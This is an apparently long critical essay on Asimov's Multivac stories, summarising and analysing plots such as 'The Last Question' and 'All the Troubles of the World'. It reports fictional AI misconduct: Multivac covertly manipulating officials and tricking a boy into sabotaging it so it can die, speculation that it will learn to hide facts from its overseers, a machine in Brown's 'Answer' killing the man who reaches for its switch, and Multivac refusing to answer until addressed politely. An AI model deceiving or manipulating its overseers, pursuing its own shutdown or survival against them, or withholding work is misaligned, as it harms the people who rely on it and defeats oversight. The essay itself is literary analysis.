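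The computer gives people what they ask for, but this can create new problems. Solar power let people reach other planets and hyperspace let them spread through the Galaxy, but now that they are immortal they are filling it too fast. MQ-17J says that in abolishing death the Galactic AC "has undone all its other solutions". A Machine that followed Calvin's version of the First Law would have foreseen the crowding and perhaps kept the secret of immortality to itself, but the Galactic AC shared it. MQ-17J's remark is the closest anyone in the story comes to complaining about the computer, and even he doesn't want to give up immortality.

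Jerrodine misses Earth and Zee Prime mourns the sun, but neither blames the computer. Lupov, who grumbles about everything else, is offended at the suggestion that he has run down Multivac. The computer doesn't complain about people either. Asimov's 1958 Multivac is tired of humanity's troubles, but this one is asked the same question over ten trillion years and shows no impatience. Its only rest is a week of idling in 2061, which Adell's question interrupts.

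### "Let there be light"

After ten trillion years the stars are gone. One by one human beings merge with AC, as Asimov now calls the computer, and he writes that each loss of identity is somehow a gain. The last mind looks out at one dark star and some thin, cooling matter, asks whether this is the end, and gets the same reply as before. Then it merges too. Matter, energy, space and time come to an end, but AC keeps going because it still has one question to answer. It has no more data to collect, but it still has to combine everything it knows in every possible way, and by doing so it learns how to reverse entropy. No man is left to tell, so it answers by demonstration. It says "Let there be light!", and there is light.

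The words come from the third verse of Genesis, and Asimov prepares the reader for them. His narrator uses the biblical phrase "it came to pass", and AC broods over Chaos, much as the spirit of God moves over dark waters in Genesis. The story's first sentence mentions the time when humanity "first stepped into the light", and the celebrations before the bet last seven days.

AC behaves like a servant up to the last page. A half-drunk technician asked it a question, Man asked it to keep working, and it carries out both requests after everyone is gone. Asimov writes that AC "might not release his consciousness" until it has answered, meaning that it has to finish the job before it can stop.

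The sentence also uses "his" for AC, although the narrator calls every earlier computer "it" and calls AC "it" only a paragraph before. The change comes after the last human mind has joined AC, which has some claim to be humanity's heir because it holds everyone who merged with it. The merger might also explain the missing data, since AC may have needed all of Man to solve the problem. Between its last "insufficient data" and its answer, all that happens is that the last mind joins, the last matter disappears and AC thinks. Asimov doesn't confirm this reading, and his phrase about correlating the data suggests that AC mostly needed time.

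Who won the five-dollar bet depends on the same point. Lupov bet that nobody could reverse entropy, and he was wrong. But Adell asked whether *mankind* would be able to, and mankind did it only if AC counts as mankind.

AC also has the power of a god and speaks like one when it uses that power, but it had to work to get it. Humans built its predecessors, it spent most of its existence not knowing the answer, and it has to organise a program and go through it step by step before it creates anything. Unlike the machine in Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer", published two years earlier, AC never calls itself a god, and nobody has a reason to switch it off. In Brown's story, people connect all the computers of the inhabited galaxies and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now, and kills the man who reaches for the switch.

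Heir seems the best of the three words for the computer, because it explains both the computer's power and its sense of obligation. Asimov ends the story on a dash, without settling whether the new light starts a different universe or our own. If it is our own, then human beings built the computer that made the universe that produced them, and neither came first.

### "By far my favorite story"

Asimov introduced the story with those words in one reprint. He explained that he had set out to tell several trillion years of human history in a short story, and had also taken on another task, presumably the creation, which he wouldn't name for fear of spoiling the ending. He said readers kept asking him whether he had written it, because they forgot the title and were never quite sure of the author, but they always remembered the ending, which satisfied him.

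Boing Boing (2015) says that Asimov wrote "The Last Question" in a single sitting. In a 1973 passage that Flashbak's *The Last Question* reprints with the date 1975, Asimov says that he got the idea all at once, wrote the story "in white-heat" and hardly changed a word. He also tells of a desperate man who telephoned long distance to ask about a story whose title he couldn't remember. Asimov interrupted him with the correct title before hearing the plot. Asimov thought the caller went away convinced that he could read minds at a thousand miles.

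According to Flashbak, Asimov began to think of "The Last Question" as his best story only when Michigan State University's Abrams Planetarium put it on in 1966, with Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in *Star Trek*, reading it aloud.

Asimov had no religious belief, but his favourite of his own stories, "The Last Question", ends with the creation from Genesis. Flashbak quotes him saying that he preferred the word "rationalism" to "atheism", since "atheism" only names what a person doesn't believe. Rationalism, as he described it, leaves God out of the discussion because God lies outside reason. AC creates the world by reason, collecting data and working on them, which may be why a rationalist could write the scene without irony.

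### The reading of the story as alienation

Cooperman finds something more worrying in it, reading Multivac as ideology in the sense used by the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser. He held that people picture their real conditions of life in an imaginary form, and that ideology "hails" them by a name, so that they accept a role when they answer to it. On this reading, the story is about people losing touch with the things they make and with their own bodies as the computer takes over.

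Some of her evidence is good. Readers first learn that Multivac corrects itself and that people tend it only lightly. As people's bodies fade, their contact with the computer grows more intimate, from coded symbols to speech to thought and finally to fusion. Jerrodd has almost forgotten what his machine's name means and doesn't care. People's names also begin to sound like model numbers, from Jerrodette I and II to VJ-23X. She could have added Zee Prime, who finds his fellow humans' bodies almost a "dead weight".

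Her claim that the computer's command of resources leads to the destruction of all material life is much harder to support, because stars burn out whether or not anyone uses them. Lupov gave the universe a trillion years, and it lasts ten trillion with the Cosmic AC rationing the energy. Lupov's estimate may be unreliable because he was drunk, but nothing else in the story suggests that the computer shortened the universe's life. She also points out that the computer's titles become grander, from Galactic to Cosmic. In the last scene, though, it is called only AC, while the people who once had serial numbers have become Man.

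Cooperman herself objects that if the story were only about ideology, it would end with the computer in full control. Instead, it ends with the computer in humanity's debt, still working on humanity's question. She therefore adds a second reading, drawn from the critic Roland Barthes, who held that every text reworks older ones and that readers can always make it mean something new. In this reading, people's repeated questions push the computer into remaking the world, which it does with a line from an older book. She concludes that the two readings work together.

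She doesn't discuss the scene that best suits Althusser, in which Jerrodd holds a slip of paper with the Microvac's true answer, tells his daughters that the Microvac will take care of everything, and destroys the slip. The girls go to bed comforted by an imaginary account of their real situation, which their father has just made up and which turns out to be correct ten trillion years later.

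## 1958: the computer that wants to die in "All the Troubles of the World"

Asimov's next Multivac story after "Jokester", "All the Troubles of the World", is about a computer that looks for a way to die after fifty years. It filled nineteen pages of a 35-cent magazine. In 1959, as Main records, Asimov included it in his collection *Nine Tomorrows* along with "The Last Question", in which a computer instead works on one question for ten trillion years.

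### Four billion files

The Multivac of 1958 knows far more about people than any earlier version. Asimov calls the work of running it the greatest industry on Earth. One large staff of civil servants feeds it data and another interprets its answers, while engineers patrol its interior and mines and factories supply its spare parts. It directs the world's economy and helps its scientists, but its most important job is to keep a file on each of the four billion people alive. Each day it extends every file one day further into the future, predicting what that person is likely to do.

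Multivac uses this calculation to produce a list of predicted crimes. Each district's Corrections department gets the forecasts for its own area, and the Central Board of Corrections in Washington gets all of them, in a stack of paper six inches thick. For each crime, Multivac names the likely offender and gives a probability. Most entries are for crimes such as fraud, larceny and arson. First-degree murder is so rare that two on one morning's list alarm the Board's Chairman, Bernard Gulliman, although neither has a probability above 15 per cent. Corrections is already watching the possible killers and their possible victims, and both probabilities are falling.

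The usual response to a predicted crime is mild. Elizabeth Manners, a Baltimore housewife, remembers that when she was a girl, a friend's father who worked in a bank was thinking of taking fifty thousand dollars. Somebody telephoned and told him to leave the money alone, and he didn't take it. The law allows officers to arrest people only for what they have already done.

The system also deters people whom agents never visit. A generation has grown up seeing agents arrive before the crime, and most people no longer think they can outsmart Multivac, so they plan fewer crimes. That leaves Multivac free to forecast smaller offences. It added wife-beating five years before the story opens, and Gulliman guesses that one day's list has two thousand cases. He expects about 30 per cent of them, some six hundred, to happen anyway, but both numbers are falling. Under the previous Chairman, who served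 for a year, there were eight murders in the whole world, or one for every five hundred million people.

### The oath at eighteen

People take over their own files at eighteen. Asimov shows the ceremony at a stadium outside Baltimore, where hundreds of young people from one district sit in rows after several days of physical and neurological examinations. Randolph Hoch, who is in charge, tells them that until now Multivac has not treated them as individuals. Every year their parents have filled in a form about their schooling, illnesses and habits. Now they must fill it in themselves and add their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds.

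Hoch admits that this is embarrassing the first time, but gives them reasons to do it. Multivac will know if they are in danger of an accident or if somebody means to hurt them. It will also know if they mean to hurt somebody else, and officials will stop them early enough that nobody has to punish them. He promises that only Multivac will see the answers, unless the authorities need them to protect the person concerned. He also warns them not to lie, because a few false answers won't fit the pattern of the others, and lying throughout produces a distorted pattern that Multivac can recognise.

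Asimov doesn't mention anyone refusing, or what would happen if someone did. The new adults parade in robes. One of them, Michael Manners, goes home that evening with his sixteen-year-old brother Ben, and both are delighted with the day.

### What people get for their privacy

Harold Quimby, who runs the complaints department at the Baltimore station, is the only character who talks about what people give up to Multivac. (Stations are this story's name for outlets, where people can ask Multivac questions.) He likes to tell people that Multivac invades their privacy. They get prosperity, peace and safety in return for their secrets, but he considers those benefits too abstract to feel like compensation. He thinks each person needs a personal reward, which the stations provide.

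Everybody lives within reach of a Multivac booth. A visitor hands in a form, types a question in the booth, and gets an answer on a card a few minutes later. The staff turn nobody away. Some people ask obscene questions about celebrities, and students try to stump Multivac with Bertrand Russell's paradox about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Most people in the queue are worried about something, and they look more hopeful as they near the front. They know that the answer may be wrong, but that no better one is available.

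Quimby's bargain is worse than he makes it sound. People give up their privacy in return for the chance to question Multivac, but they give up more by asking, because Multivac files every question as another fact about the person who asked it. Hoch's promise that nobody will read the files doesn't protect them much. When Corrections officers come to the station to ask about Ben, Quimby gets out the boy's question and Multivac's answer, and the officers send both to headquarters at once.

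### A term without a murder

Gulliman is four weeks into a one-year term and wants to be the first Chairman to finish without a murder on Earth. He threatens to punish his co-ordinator, Ali Othman, if one is not prevented. His motive is political. The daily lists have shrunk by 8 per cent since his first week, and he knows he had nothing to do with the decline, but the voters don't know that.

Gulliman also wants Multivac to pick out people likely to develop diabetes, tuberculosis or cancer, so that doctors can treat them early, and he has ordered a study of whether it could. Multivac carries out the study itself and reports that it can. Gulliman expects to benefit from the idea, but it is still a good one, because thousands of people would live longer. Nobody objects to it until Othman does on the last pages.

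Othman is a permanent civil servant who has worked with Multivac since both were much younger, and Gulliman finds his proprietary manner infuriating. Othman thinks elected politicians care mainly about protecting themselves. So when Multivac forecasts something much worse than a murder, he and his assistant, Rafe Leemy, leave it off the list that goes to the Chairman because they expect him to panic and get in the way. Asimov also keeps the reader from knowing what the crime is until Othman has to confess that Multivac has predicted an attempt to destroy it.

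### The wrong Manners

The name on the forecast is Joseph Manners, Ben and Michael's father, and the probability is 12.3 per cent. Othman decides only to watch him for now. He remarks that with almost any other crime they would leave a figure like that alone for a while, since it might go away by itself.

The figure goes up instead. The officials confine Manners to his house, and it goes up again, to 17.3 per cent. Leemy suggests that Manners has accomplices who must now strike at once or lose their chance. Othman thinks accomplices would scatter if the police had one of them, and Multivac hasn't named any. He admits he has no idea why the odds are rising, and has an officer drag Manners out of his living room despite Manners's protest that the law doesn't allow it. The probability reaches 22.4 per cent. Interrogators put Manners under "Psychic Probing" and find no trace of a crime, and Othman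 begins to wonder whether Multivac has gone crazy.

Then an officer at the house telephones to ask whether the rest of the family may still come and go, since the younger son, Ben, has gone out and not come back. Othman clutches his hair when he learns that Ben is sixteen. At that age Ben has no file of his own and his father reports on him, so a forecast about Ben would appear under Joseph's name. Othman sends every available man to look for the boy. Five minutes later the figure has dropped to 19.6 per cent.

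Ben had listened behind the door while the officer took his father away. That afternoon he had heard Hoch say that anyone with a personal problem could bring it to Multivac, so he slipped out the back way. The guard there checked his papers and let him go, because the orders covered only his father. At Quimby's station Ben typed that his father was under arrest, that the family didn't know what crime he was supposed to be planning, and that they wanted to help him.

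The long card he received told him to take the expressway to Washington and get off at Connecticut Avenue. There he was to tell the guard at a special exit that he was a courier for a Dr Trumbull, and give a similar message to the men inside. Ben couldn't see what this had to do with his question, but he had complete faith in Multivac and left at a run. Deep inside the computer, a man at a control panel called him "Jim" and sent him on. Ben was supposed to find a small lever and push it down when a certain light turned red, but two men caught him by the elbows before he could do it. Corrections had traced him to the station an hour after he left, and Othman, reading a copy of the card, had fainted.

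| Chance of the crime | What the officials had just done | How this affected Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | nothing yet | he was enjoying the ceremony, or about to |
| 17.3% | watched his father, then confined him to the house | he came home to frightened parents |
| 22.4% | arrested and probed his father | he went to ask Multivac for help |
| 19.6% | started looking for Ben | he now had men after him |
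| under 4% | read his card and sent men to catch him | they knew where he was going |

### What the odds imply

Othman later says that Ben would never have gone to the station if nobody had arrested his father. If that is right, the first probability has two parts. One is the chance that the officials would go as far as an arrest, and the other is the chance that Ben would then pull the lever. After the arrest the figure was 22.4 per cent, so:

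0.123 = (chance of the arrest) × 0.224

The chance of the arrest comes out at about 55 per cent. By the same method, the rise from 12.3 to 17.3 per cent implies that Multivac put the chance of house arrest at about 71 per cent, and the rise from 17.3 to 22.4 implies that it put the chance of a full arrest after that at about 77 per cent. So Multivac was forecasting what Othman would do. It thought him slightly more likely than not to fall for the plan, and even if he did, it gave Ben less than one chance in four.

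Asimov almost certainly didn't work this out. He probably wanted a number that rose about five points whenever the officials acted. But the sum shows why Othman is so confused. He treats the figure as the odds of what Manners will do, when it mostly depends on what Othman himself does. Watching a suspect normally lowers the odds, as it did with the two possible murderers that morning. With Manners, each measure raises them, and Othman responds each time with a stronger one.

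He could have stopped the plot by doing nothing. If he had left a 12.3 per cent forecast alone, as he usually did, Ben would have had no reason to go to a booth. He was afraid to ignore this one because the intended victim was Multivac. The plan works only on people who value the computer so highly that they will arrest an innocent man to protect it.

Multivac's plan also needs secrecy. The man at the bank learned from the telephone call exactly what the government thought he was about to do, but when Joseph Manners begs the officer to tell him what he is supposed to be planning, even whether it is murder, he gets no answer. If the officer had told the family that somebody was going to attack Multivac, Ben might have questioned the card that sent him into the middle of Multivac, with a false story, to pull a lever. Nobody tells the family that the chance of an attack was less than one in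 five at the time of the arrest. Michael, the new adult, knows only that Multivac doesn't make mistakes, so he suggests that his father may subconsciously resent his supervisor.

### Two records that Multivac could not hide

Othman gives two explanations for the mistaken name. When he first learns about Ben, he blames himself for forgetting a filing rule that everybody knows. Later he tells Gulliman that Multivac deliberately did not distinguish between father and son, to mislead officials.

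The evidence that Multivac acted deliberately is better than Othman seems to realise. By his own account, Multivac chose the family because Ben looks exactly like one of Dr Trumbull's pages, which is why the man at the panel called him Jim. Multivac must therefore know Ben's face, whichever file holds it, and could have pointed to him if it had wanted to. It had also singled him out earlier, when it gave him the family's one seat at the oath ceremony, although his parents had applied too. There Ben heard Hoch invite people to bring their troubles to Multivac, only hours before he had a trouble to bring. Othman never mentions the ticket. Perhaps Asimov only needed a way to get the boy into the stadium, but if the ticket was part of Multivac's plan, the preparations began before it gave the officials any warning.

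Multivac has no hands, and Asimov gives it no robots in this story, so it needs a person to pull the lever. It uses its two ordinary ways of dealing with people, sending the officials a forecast and Ben an answer.

Each of these leaves a record, and Othman thinks the records defeated Multivac. Its instructions obliged it to report the chance of its own destruction, so it could not stop the figure from rising when the officials made mistakes or falling when they began looking for Ben. It also had to keep a copy of the card, which gave the officials Ben's route. Othman calls Multivac an amateur for this.

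But he is only half right about the forecast. Multivac needed the officials to see the first figure, because without it nobody would have suspected Joseph Manners, and there would have been no arrest and no visit to the booth. The later figures gave the plan away. The copy of the card did not help Multivac at all and may have been the more serious handicap, since the search had reduced the probability by less than three points before anybody read the card.

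Othman predicts that Multivac will learn deceit with practice, hiding some facts and failing to record others. Othman has hidden facts himself. He left the worst crime in history off Gulliman's list, and when Gulliman asks why, Asimov writes that Othman "half-truthed out of it". Multivac has already used deceit by having Ben lie to a guard, but as far as anyone knows, it has not yet falsified its own records.

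Othman is too quick to assume that Multivac could learn not to keep the copy. If a rule in its instructions required the copy, more experience of plotting wouldn't necessarily remove the rule. Multivac might simply learn to plan around it, for instance by finding somebody whose question wouldn't attract attention. Othman assumes the rules will give way because he has decided that Multivac is alive, and he expects living things to learn. He may be right, but he is predicting all the later attempts from a single failed one.

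### Too good, and tired

Gulliman wants to know why Multivac would do this and whether anyone can repair it. Othman doesn't think anyone can. His explanation, which he says has only just occurred to him, is that Multivac is "too good". It has grown so complicated that it reacts like a living thing, and for more than fifty years people have been giving it their secrets, their evil and their private worries. Othman says that it is tired, and now people plan to give it their diseases as well.

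He can't mean that Multivac has too much computing to do. Asimov puts the number of circuits at a quadrillion or more, and perhaps five million of them, or one in two hundred million, are answering questions at any given moment. Even if every circuit worked on the four billion files, there would be 250,000 circuits for each person. Engineers replace whatever wears out. When Gulliman asked whether it could take on disease, Multivac reported that it could.

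Asimov says that an answer takes minutes. If each one takes five minutes and uses one circuit, five million circuits can answer 1.4 billion questions a day, about one for every three people on Earth. Some of those questions are jokes and homework, but many come from people like the gaunt woman behind Ben in the queue, who looks troubled. Multivac also has to consider everything that four billion people are ashamed of, and which of them may hurt somebody tomorrow. It never gets a break. The technicians in "Question" left their Multivac alone when nobody needed it, and the Multivac in "The Last Question" had a week's rest in 2061, though its successors never tire.

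So "tired" might be a reasonable word for a mind that has had to look at too much misery. But if the burden is the problem, the obvious treatment is to lighten it. Gulliman could cancel the disease plan that afternoon, and the government could close the booths at night or stop asking for innermost thoughts. Othman doesn't propose any of this. He despairs and tells Gulliman that he will be the last Chairman of the Board.

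He proposes a test. With Gulliman's permission, he uses the machine in the Chairman's office to ask Multivac what it wants more than anything else. After a long pause, a small card comes out that reads "I want to die."

Othman had just guessed that Multivac was trying to destroy itself because it was tired. The answer is good evidence that it was trying to destroy itself, but not that tiredness was the reason. A computer that had grown bored, hated what it knew about people, or concluded they would be better off without it would give the same answer. Othman could ask Multivac why it wants to die, or what would make it want to live. Nobody in the room asks either question, though the whole world has been in the habit of asking Multivac about everything for fifty years. The story ends with Multivac's answer on the card.

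Othman says that nobody has ever asked Multivac what it wants. That is a little hard to believe, given how many students have tried to stump it, but if he is right, people have told it what they want for half a century without asking. Its answer, that it wants to die, is remarkably frank for a machine that he expects to start lying. A practised deceiver would have said that it wanted to serve humanity. Either Multivac hasn't learned to lie yet, or it doesn't mind people knowing that it wants to die.

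### An older wish

In an introduction to the story, Asimov said that he had taken its last line from a touching tale about an old sibyl, or prophetess, which he had made longer, more intricate and more modern. The tale must be the one in Petronius's *Satyricon*, a first-century Roman novel, where a boastful freedman named Trimalchio claims to have seen the Sibyl of Cumae hanging in a jar. When boys asked her what she wanted, she said that she wanted to die. In Ovid's account, the god Apollo had granted her as many years as there were grains in a handful of dust, but she had forgotten to ask him for youth.

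T. S. Eliot put the passage about the Sibyl at the head of *The Waste Land* in 1922. Dante Gabriel Rossetti had translated it around 1873, and according to the Rossetti Archive, Eliot almost certainly took it from him. The archive reads the Sibyl's wish to die, in both poets, as pointing towards some kind of new life. Multivac's wish doesn't point towards anything further. "The Last Question" ends with light after the end of everything, while this story ends with only a card on a desk.

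The comparison suits Multivac in other ways. People consulted the Sibyl about their futures, but the boys ask her about herself. The gift that keeps her alive was not meant to make her suffer, and neither were the patrols of engineers and stores of spare parts that keep Multivac running.

### A month's repairs

By Gulliman's account, Multivac's plan would not have killed it, though neither official points this out. If Ben had pulled the lever, enough circuits would have burned out to need a month of repairs. Multivac would then presumably have been running again, with the same four billion files and a backlog of crimes from the month it was down.

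A month out of action sounds more like a rest than a death, which would fit Othman's word "tired". But Multivac asks for death on the card, so if its plan was sensible, there must be another explanation. The plan may have been the best Multivac could manage on a first attempt, with a boy as its accomplice. Or a month may have been enough to kill it. Gulliman says that the destruction of Multivac for even a short time would have brought down the government and the economy. The economy Multivac directs includes the mines and factories that make its spare parts, so engineers might have started the repairs and been unable to finish them. Asimov doesn't make this connection, but it follows from what he says on the first and last pages.

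The story also suggests what Multivac's death would do to everybody else. Leemy says early on that failure to protect it would be just about the end of the world, and Othman says that nobody would be left to care what happened to the two of them. They may be exaggerating, since their careers depend on the machine, but no one in the story has any other way of running things. People refrain from crime partly because they believe they can't get away with it, and nobody knows how many would still do so if the forecasts stopped. The officials can't even read the lists, so they couldn't take them over. According to Main's bibliography, Asimov had already published "The Feeling of Power" in February 1958. In that story, also about dependence on computers, a technician amazes the authorities by doing arithmetic without one.

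### Victim and saboteur

Multivac is arguably the victim in this story. Nobody asked whether it wanted the job, it can't resign, and people kept giving it more work because it did the job well. After serious crime fell, they had it predict lesser crimes, and when those fell too, Gulliman considered adding disease. When Gulliman hears that something is wrong with Multivac, he thinks first of the government and the economy, and then asks if it can be fixed. Only Othman speaks of it with any pity.

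But Multivac also behaves badly. It has an innocent man seized in front of his wife and sons, and it sends a frightened sixteen-year-old into a guarded building to commit, without knowing it, the worst crime on record. If the boy had succeeded, the collapse that Gulliman describes would have hit four billion people who trusted Multivac. The Machines of 1950, which hid their decisions, protected themselves because their loss would harm humanity. If Gulliman is right, Multivac expects its own loss to do at least as much harm, and it goes ahead anyway. Asimov doesn't mention a First Law in the story, and a computer bound by one could hardly have made such a plan.

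Even so, Multivac keeps its word to Ben. He asked for help for his father, Joseph Manners, and the instructions on the card provided it. Othman tells Gulliman that the boy's father is free, that the whole family must be compensated for false imprisonment, and that Ben only followed Multivac's advice. Joseph needed help only because of Multivac, but the answer was still the best available, as promised at the stations, and it would have been hard to clear him faster than by showing the officials who was really behind the plot.

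So "both" is the fairest answer. The system isn't set up to detect a criminal of this kind. Corrections looks for intentions in human files, but Ben had none, and even probing found none in his father's mind. Only Multivac had a plan, and nobody keeps a file on it. In Asimov's 1975 story the saboteur is a human being, and the question of what people lose looks rather different.

### The film

In 1978 Dianne Haak-Edson directed a 22-minute film of Asimov's story. According to a fan's scene-by-scene description, it keeps most of the plot but removes the references to Baltimore and Washington. Asimov's Ali Othman becomes a woman, Barbara Hammond. When the Chairman demands a study of whether Multivac could predict illness, she points out to Leemy that one has existed for six months and that he is about to take the credit for it.

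The biggest change is at the end. In the story, Multivac answers once, on a small card, and the text ends there. In the film, it has a voice, a light tenor with an echo, and keeps repeating that it wants to die through most of the closing credits, while the camera moves over circuit boards and turning reels of tape. Then the reels and the sound stop together. The fan takes this to mean that Multivac has died. If so, Othman's prediction comes true in the film, and Multivac takes only a few minutes to carry it out.

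## 1959 to 1968: a computer that is cheated, overruled and asked politely

After "All the Troubles of the World", Asimov did not return to a Multivac that runs the world until December 1974. He published four other Multivac stories in between. In the first, people look things up in the computer at a party; in the second, they feed it invented figures; in the third, they think of a better idea than the one they wanted to use it for; and in the fourth, they offend it.

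### A typewriter at a party

Asimov finished "Anniversary" on 22 November 1958, sixteen months after his story about Multivac wanting to die. According to Asimov Reviews, the magazine *Amazing* commissioned it to mark twenty years since his first sale, "Marooned Off Vesta", which is about the wreck of a spaceship called the *Silver Queen*. "Anniversary" returns to the survivors twenty years later, when hardly anyone remembers them.

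According to Textopian's plot summary, *Anniversary* opens with Warren Moore and Mark Brandon's yearly celebration of their rescue from a wreck, which they hold behind darkened windows with ration sticks and a bottle of Martian water. This time Brandon has brought the third survivor, Mike Shea, who is retiring from space. People once wrote songs about the three of them, but the public now remembers only Horace Quentin, a famous scientist who died in the wreck, and Brandon thinks they can change that.

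To find out more, they ask Multivac from Moore's home. *Anniversary by Isaac Asimov*, a review in Amazing Stories, describes the outlet as a machine like a typewriter, connected to an enormous computer, and compares the scene to a first session on a PC. The questioners in "Jokester" were a tiny elite, and those in the 1958 story had to queue at a station. Moore and his guests just sit down and type, and their only reason is that they are tired of being forgotten.

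The family in "The Last Question" also had a computer at home, but theirs was a complete machine built into their ship. Moore has only a keyboard connected to the giant computer elsewhere. Wikifiction (2018) therefore describes the three men as "googling", though it regrets that Asimov gave the computer a minor part. The mystery is about Quentin's work and the anopticon, a device without lenses that can serve as a telescope or a microscope, and the men use Multivac as a reference library.

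Moore's outlet does raise a new difficulty, because the three men use it to try to get private information about other people. At a station, a clerk like Quimby could at least see who was asking, but no clerk sees who is using a home outlet. Any protection has to be part of the computer's own instructions, and the Wikifiction blogger credits Asimov with expecting "thoughtfully designed programming" to keep such machines under control. In 1958, people feared, if anything, what the government might learn from Multivac. With an outlet in every home, they also have to consider what their neighbours might learn.

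### Three confessions under the celebrations

Asimov finished "The Machine That Won the War" on 23 May 1961. By then he was writing mostly popular science, and in *Nightfall Two* (1971) he introduced the story as one he wrote every so often to prove to science-fiction fans that he was still alive.

Earth has just destroyed the Denebians after a war of more than ten years, and crowds are cheering for Multivac, which everyone believes predicted the enemy's moves and directed Earth's own. Three tired men have gone to its underground chambers to get away from the noise. One of them, Chief Programmer John Henderson, can't bear the guilt any longer and says that Multivac had nothing to do with the victory. One after another, the three explain what really happened.

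| Stage | Who interfered | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on production, resources and manpower | civilian and military leaders | hid bad news and exaggerated good news | to look better than their rivals |
| Feeding the data to Multivac | John Henderson, Chief Programmer | replaced the figures with ones that looked right to him | the reports had become meaningless |
| Interpreting Multivac's results | Max Jablonsky, Chief Interpreter | altered them by intuition | the computer no longer worked reliably |
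| Deciding what to do | Lamar Swift, Executive Director of the Solar Federation | tossed a coin over the hardest choices | he was never sure what the results meant |

At first Henderson changed only figures that were obviously impossible. When no disaster followed, he grew bolder, and by the end he was writing whatever data he needed. He even had an annex of Multivac produce some of it, using a program of his own. He insists that the figures weren't random, because he put in the biases he thought necessary. The data on the enemy was no better, because Earth had lost its "Spy-warp", its means of watching the Denebians, and the authorities didn't dare make that public.

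Jablonsky ignored three reports that somebody was using the annex without permission, because he already knew that nothing Multivac produced could be trusted. His best technicians had left to look after computers on a thousand devices in space, and he had to manage with untrained youngsters and veterans whose knowledge was out of date. He didn't trust the new components either. He called his own adjustments "the bugger factor".

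Each man had a reason for keeping quiet. Henderson thought that if he told Swift, Swift would have to replace him and refuse to believe him, because the whole war effort depended on Multivac. As a result, Henderson invented data for a computer he supposed was working, while Jablonsky corrected for bad circuits without knowing that the data was invented. Jablonsky remarks that they could have spared each other a good deal of agony. Talking might also have reduced the risk to Earth, since two corrections made separately can add up as easily as cancel out.

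The Machines of 1950 would have been much harder to fool, and even the Multivac of 1958 could tell when somebody lied to it. The Multivac of 1961 accepts years of invented statistics, apparently without objecting. It has no lines in the story, and nobody wonders whether it wants anything.

### What the coin decided

Swift says that a machine did win the war, "a very simple computing device", and flips a coin. Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, an article for teachers, describes him as a leader who ignored Multivac. But in the story, Swift says he didn't place "too much reliance" on the reports and used the coin whenever he had a particularly hard decision. He may have followed Multivac on the easier ones.

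On the hard ones, nothing the others did could have mattered. Suppose that a decision has one right answer and one wrong answer, and that Multivac's report recommends the right one 80 per cent of the time. If the coin tells Swift whether to follow the report, his chance of being right is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Whether the report was right 60 per cent of the time or always, the coin would still be right half the time. Henderson's intuition, Jablonsky's intuition and the computer therefore had no effect on the odds of a correct decision. This makes Earth's victory rather surprising. If ten of these decisions could each have lost the war, a coin would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

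So either Earth was very lucky or the hard decisions weren't that important. The second is easy to believe, since a decision may be hard because the two choices look equally good, and then flipping a coin does little harm and saves time. In that case, neither the coin nor Multivac won the war. Asimov doesn't describe the battles, so the reader can't tell whether better ships, greater numbers or the enemy's mistakes decided it.

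Multivac may still have helped by keeping up morale, whether or not its answers were right. Henderson asks what else could have done so except the belief that it would outguess the Denebians, who had no such computer. That belief encouraged everybody except the three men closest to the machine, and it would have done so even with the machine switched off.

Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) argues that relying on the coin is the same as relying on Multivac, because both let Swift escape personal responsibility. Swift nearly admits this when he praises the coin for lifting the load of decision from an executive's shoulders. But the coin left him more exposed to public blame. If he had followed Multivac and lost, he could have blamed the machine, and most of Earth would have understood. Nobody would have forgiven him for losing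 on a coin toss.

Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) stresses guilt and the urge to confess. That reading fits Henderson, who speaks because he has to, better than it fits the others. Jablonsky lights a cigarette and smiles, and Swift feels "tremendous relief" at learning he had been right to doubt the reports.

Asimov wrote in the opening pages of *Nightfall Two* that he usually shared the feeling his stories leave with the reader, with some exceptions. If this story isn't an exception, then by 1961 he found the idea of a computer in command rather funny, and its human staff even funnier.

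### Mrs Cremona's suggestion

"My Son, the Physicist" appeared in February 1962 in an advertisement for Hoffman Electronics, which paid well-known writers for stories related to communications. Gerard Cremona has picked up radio signals from Pluto, apparently from an expedition that set out for Ganymede four years earlier with a year's supplies. He suspects that extraterrestrials have helped it. Radio takes six hours to reach Pluto, so each reply takes twelve hours. Cremona wants the Army to clear every other problem off its Multivac and use it to look for a way to save perhaps 10 per cent of the messages. His visiting mother tells both sides to talk continuously instead of waiting for replies, and Cremona and the general rush off to do it. Multivac is only mentioned in the story, as Army equipment that a general can lend.

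### Why Multivac stopped answering

In "Key Item", a four-page story in the July issue of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1968), people depend much more on the computer. The world's economy relies on Multivac, which has answered nothing for three days, and six teams of technicians are searching its corridors. Jack Weaver, who has just come out of the machine exhausted, thinks a relay has stuck somewhere. He resents that Todd Nemerson has been sitting on a stool, thinking.

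Nemerson reasons from Multivac's design. If one part had failed, the computer would have switched to other circuits, located the fault and repaired it. Instead it won't answer the question or tell anyone what is wrong. Nemerson points out that scientists have spent a century adding to Multivac's complexity, which now nearly matches a human brain's. In "Question", two technicians argued over whether such a machine could think, and they hadn't agreed when the machine frightened them. Nemerson doesn't need to settle that, because he only proposes to look for the kind of reason a person would have for not answering.

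Nemerson asks Weaver why a man who knew an answer might refuse to give it. Weaver can think only of a brain tumour, unconsciousness and drink, so Nemerson has Weaver ask him the question exactly as he would ask Multivac. The question seems to concern the price of wheat, and Weaver talks about farm unrest, the jet stream and the sun's output.

Programmers always talk to Multivac while they feed in the data. Officially, this keeps them from becoming neurotic about a machine that knows so much more than they do, by turning a "metal monster" into a "protective father-image". Nemerson suspects that Multivac needs the talk more than they do. When Weaver finishes by telling Multivac to work it out and "give us the answer pronto", Nemerson understands why it doesn't answer, because he wouldn't answer either if someone spoke to him that way.

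They run the program for the twelfth time, with Nemerson speaking. At the end he adds "Please!", and the computer goes "joyously" to work.

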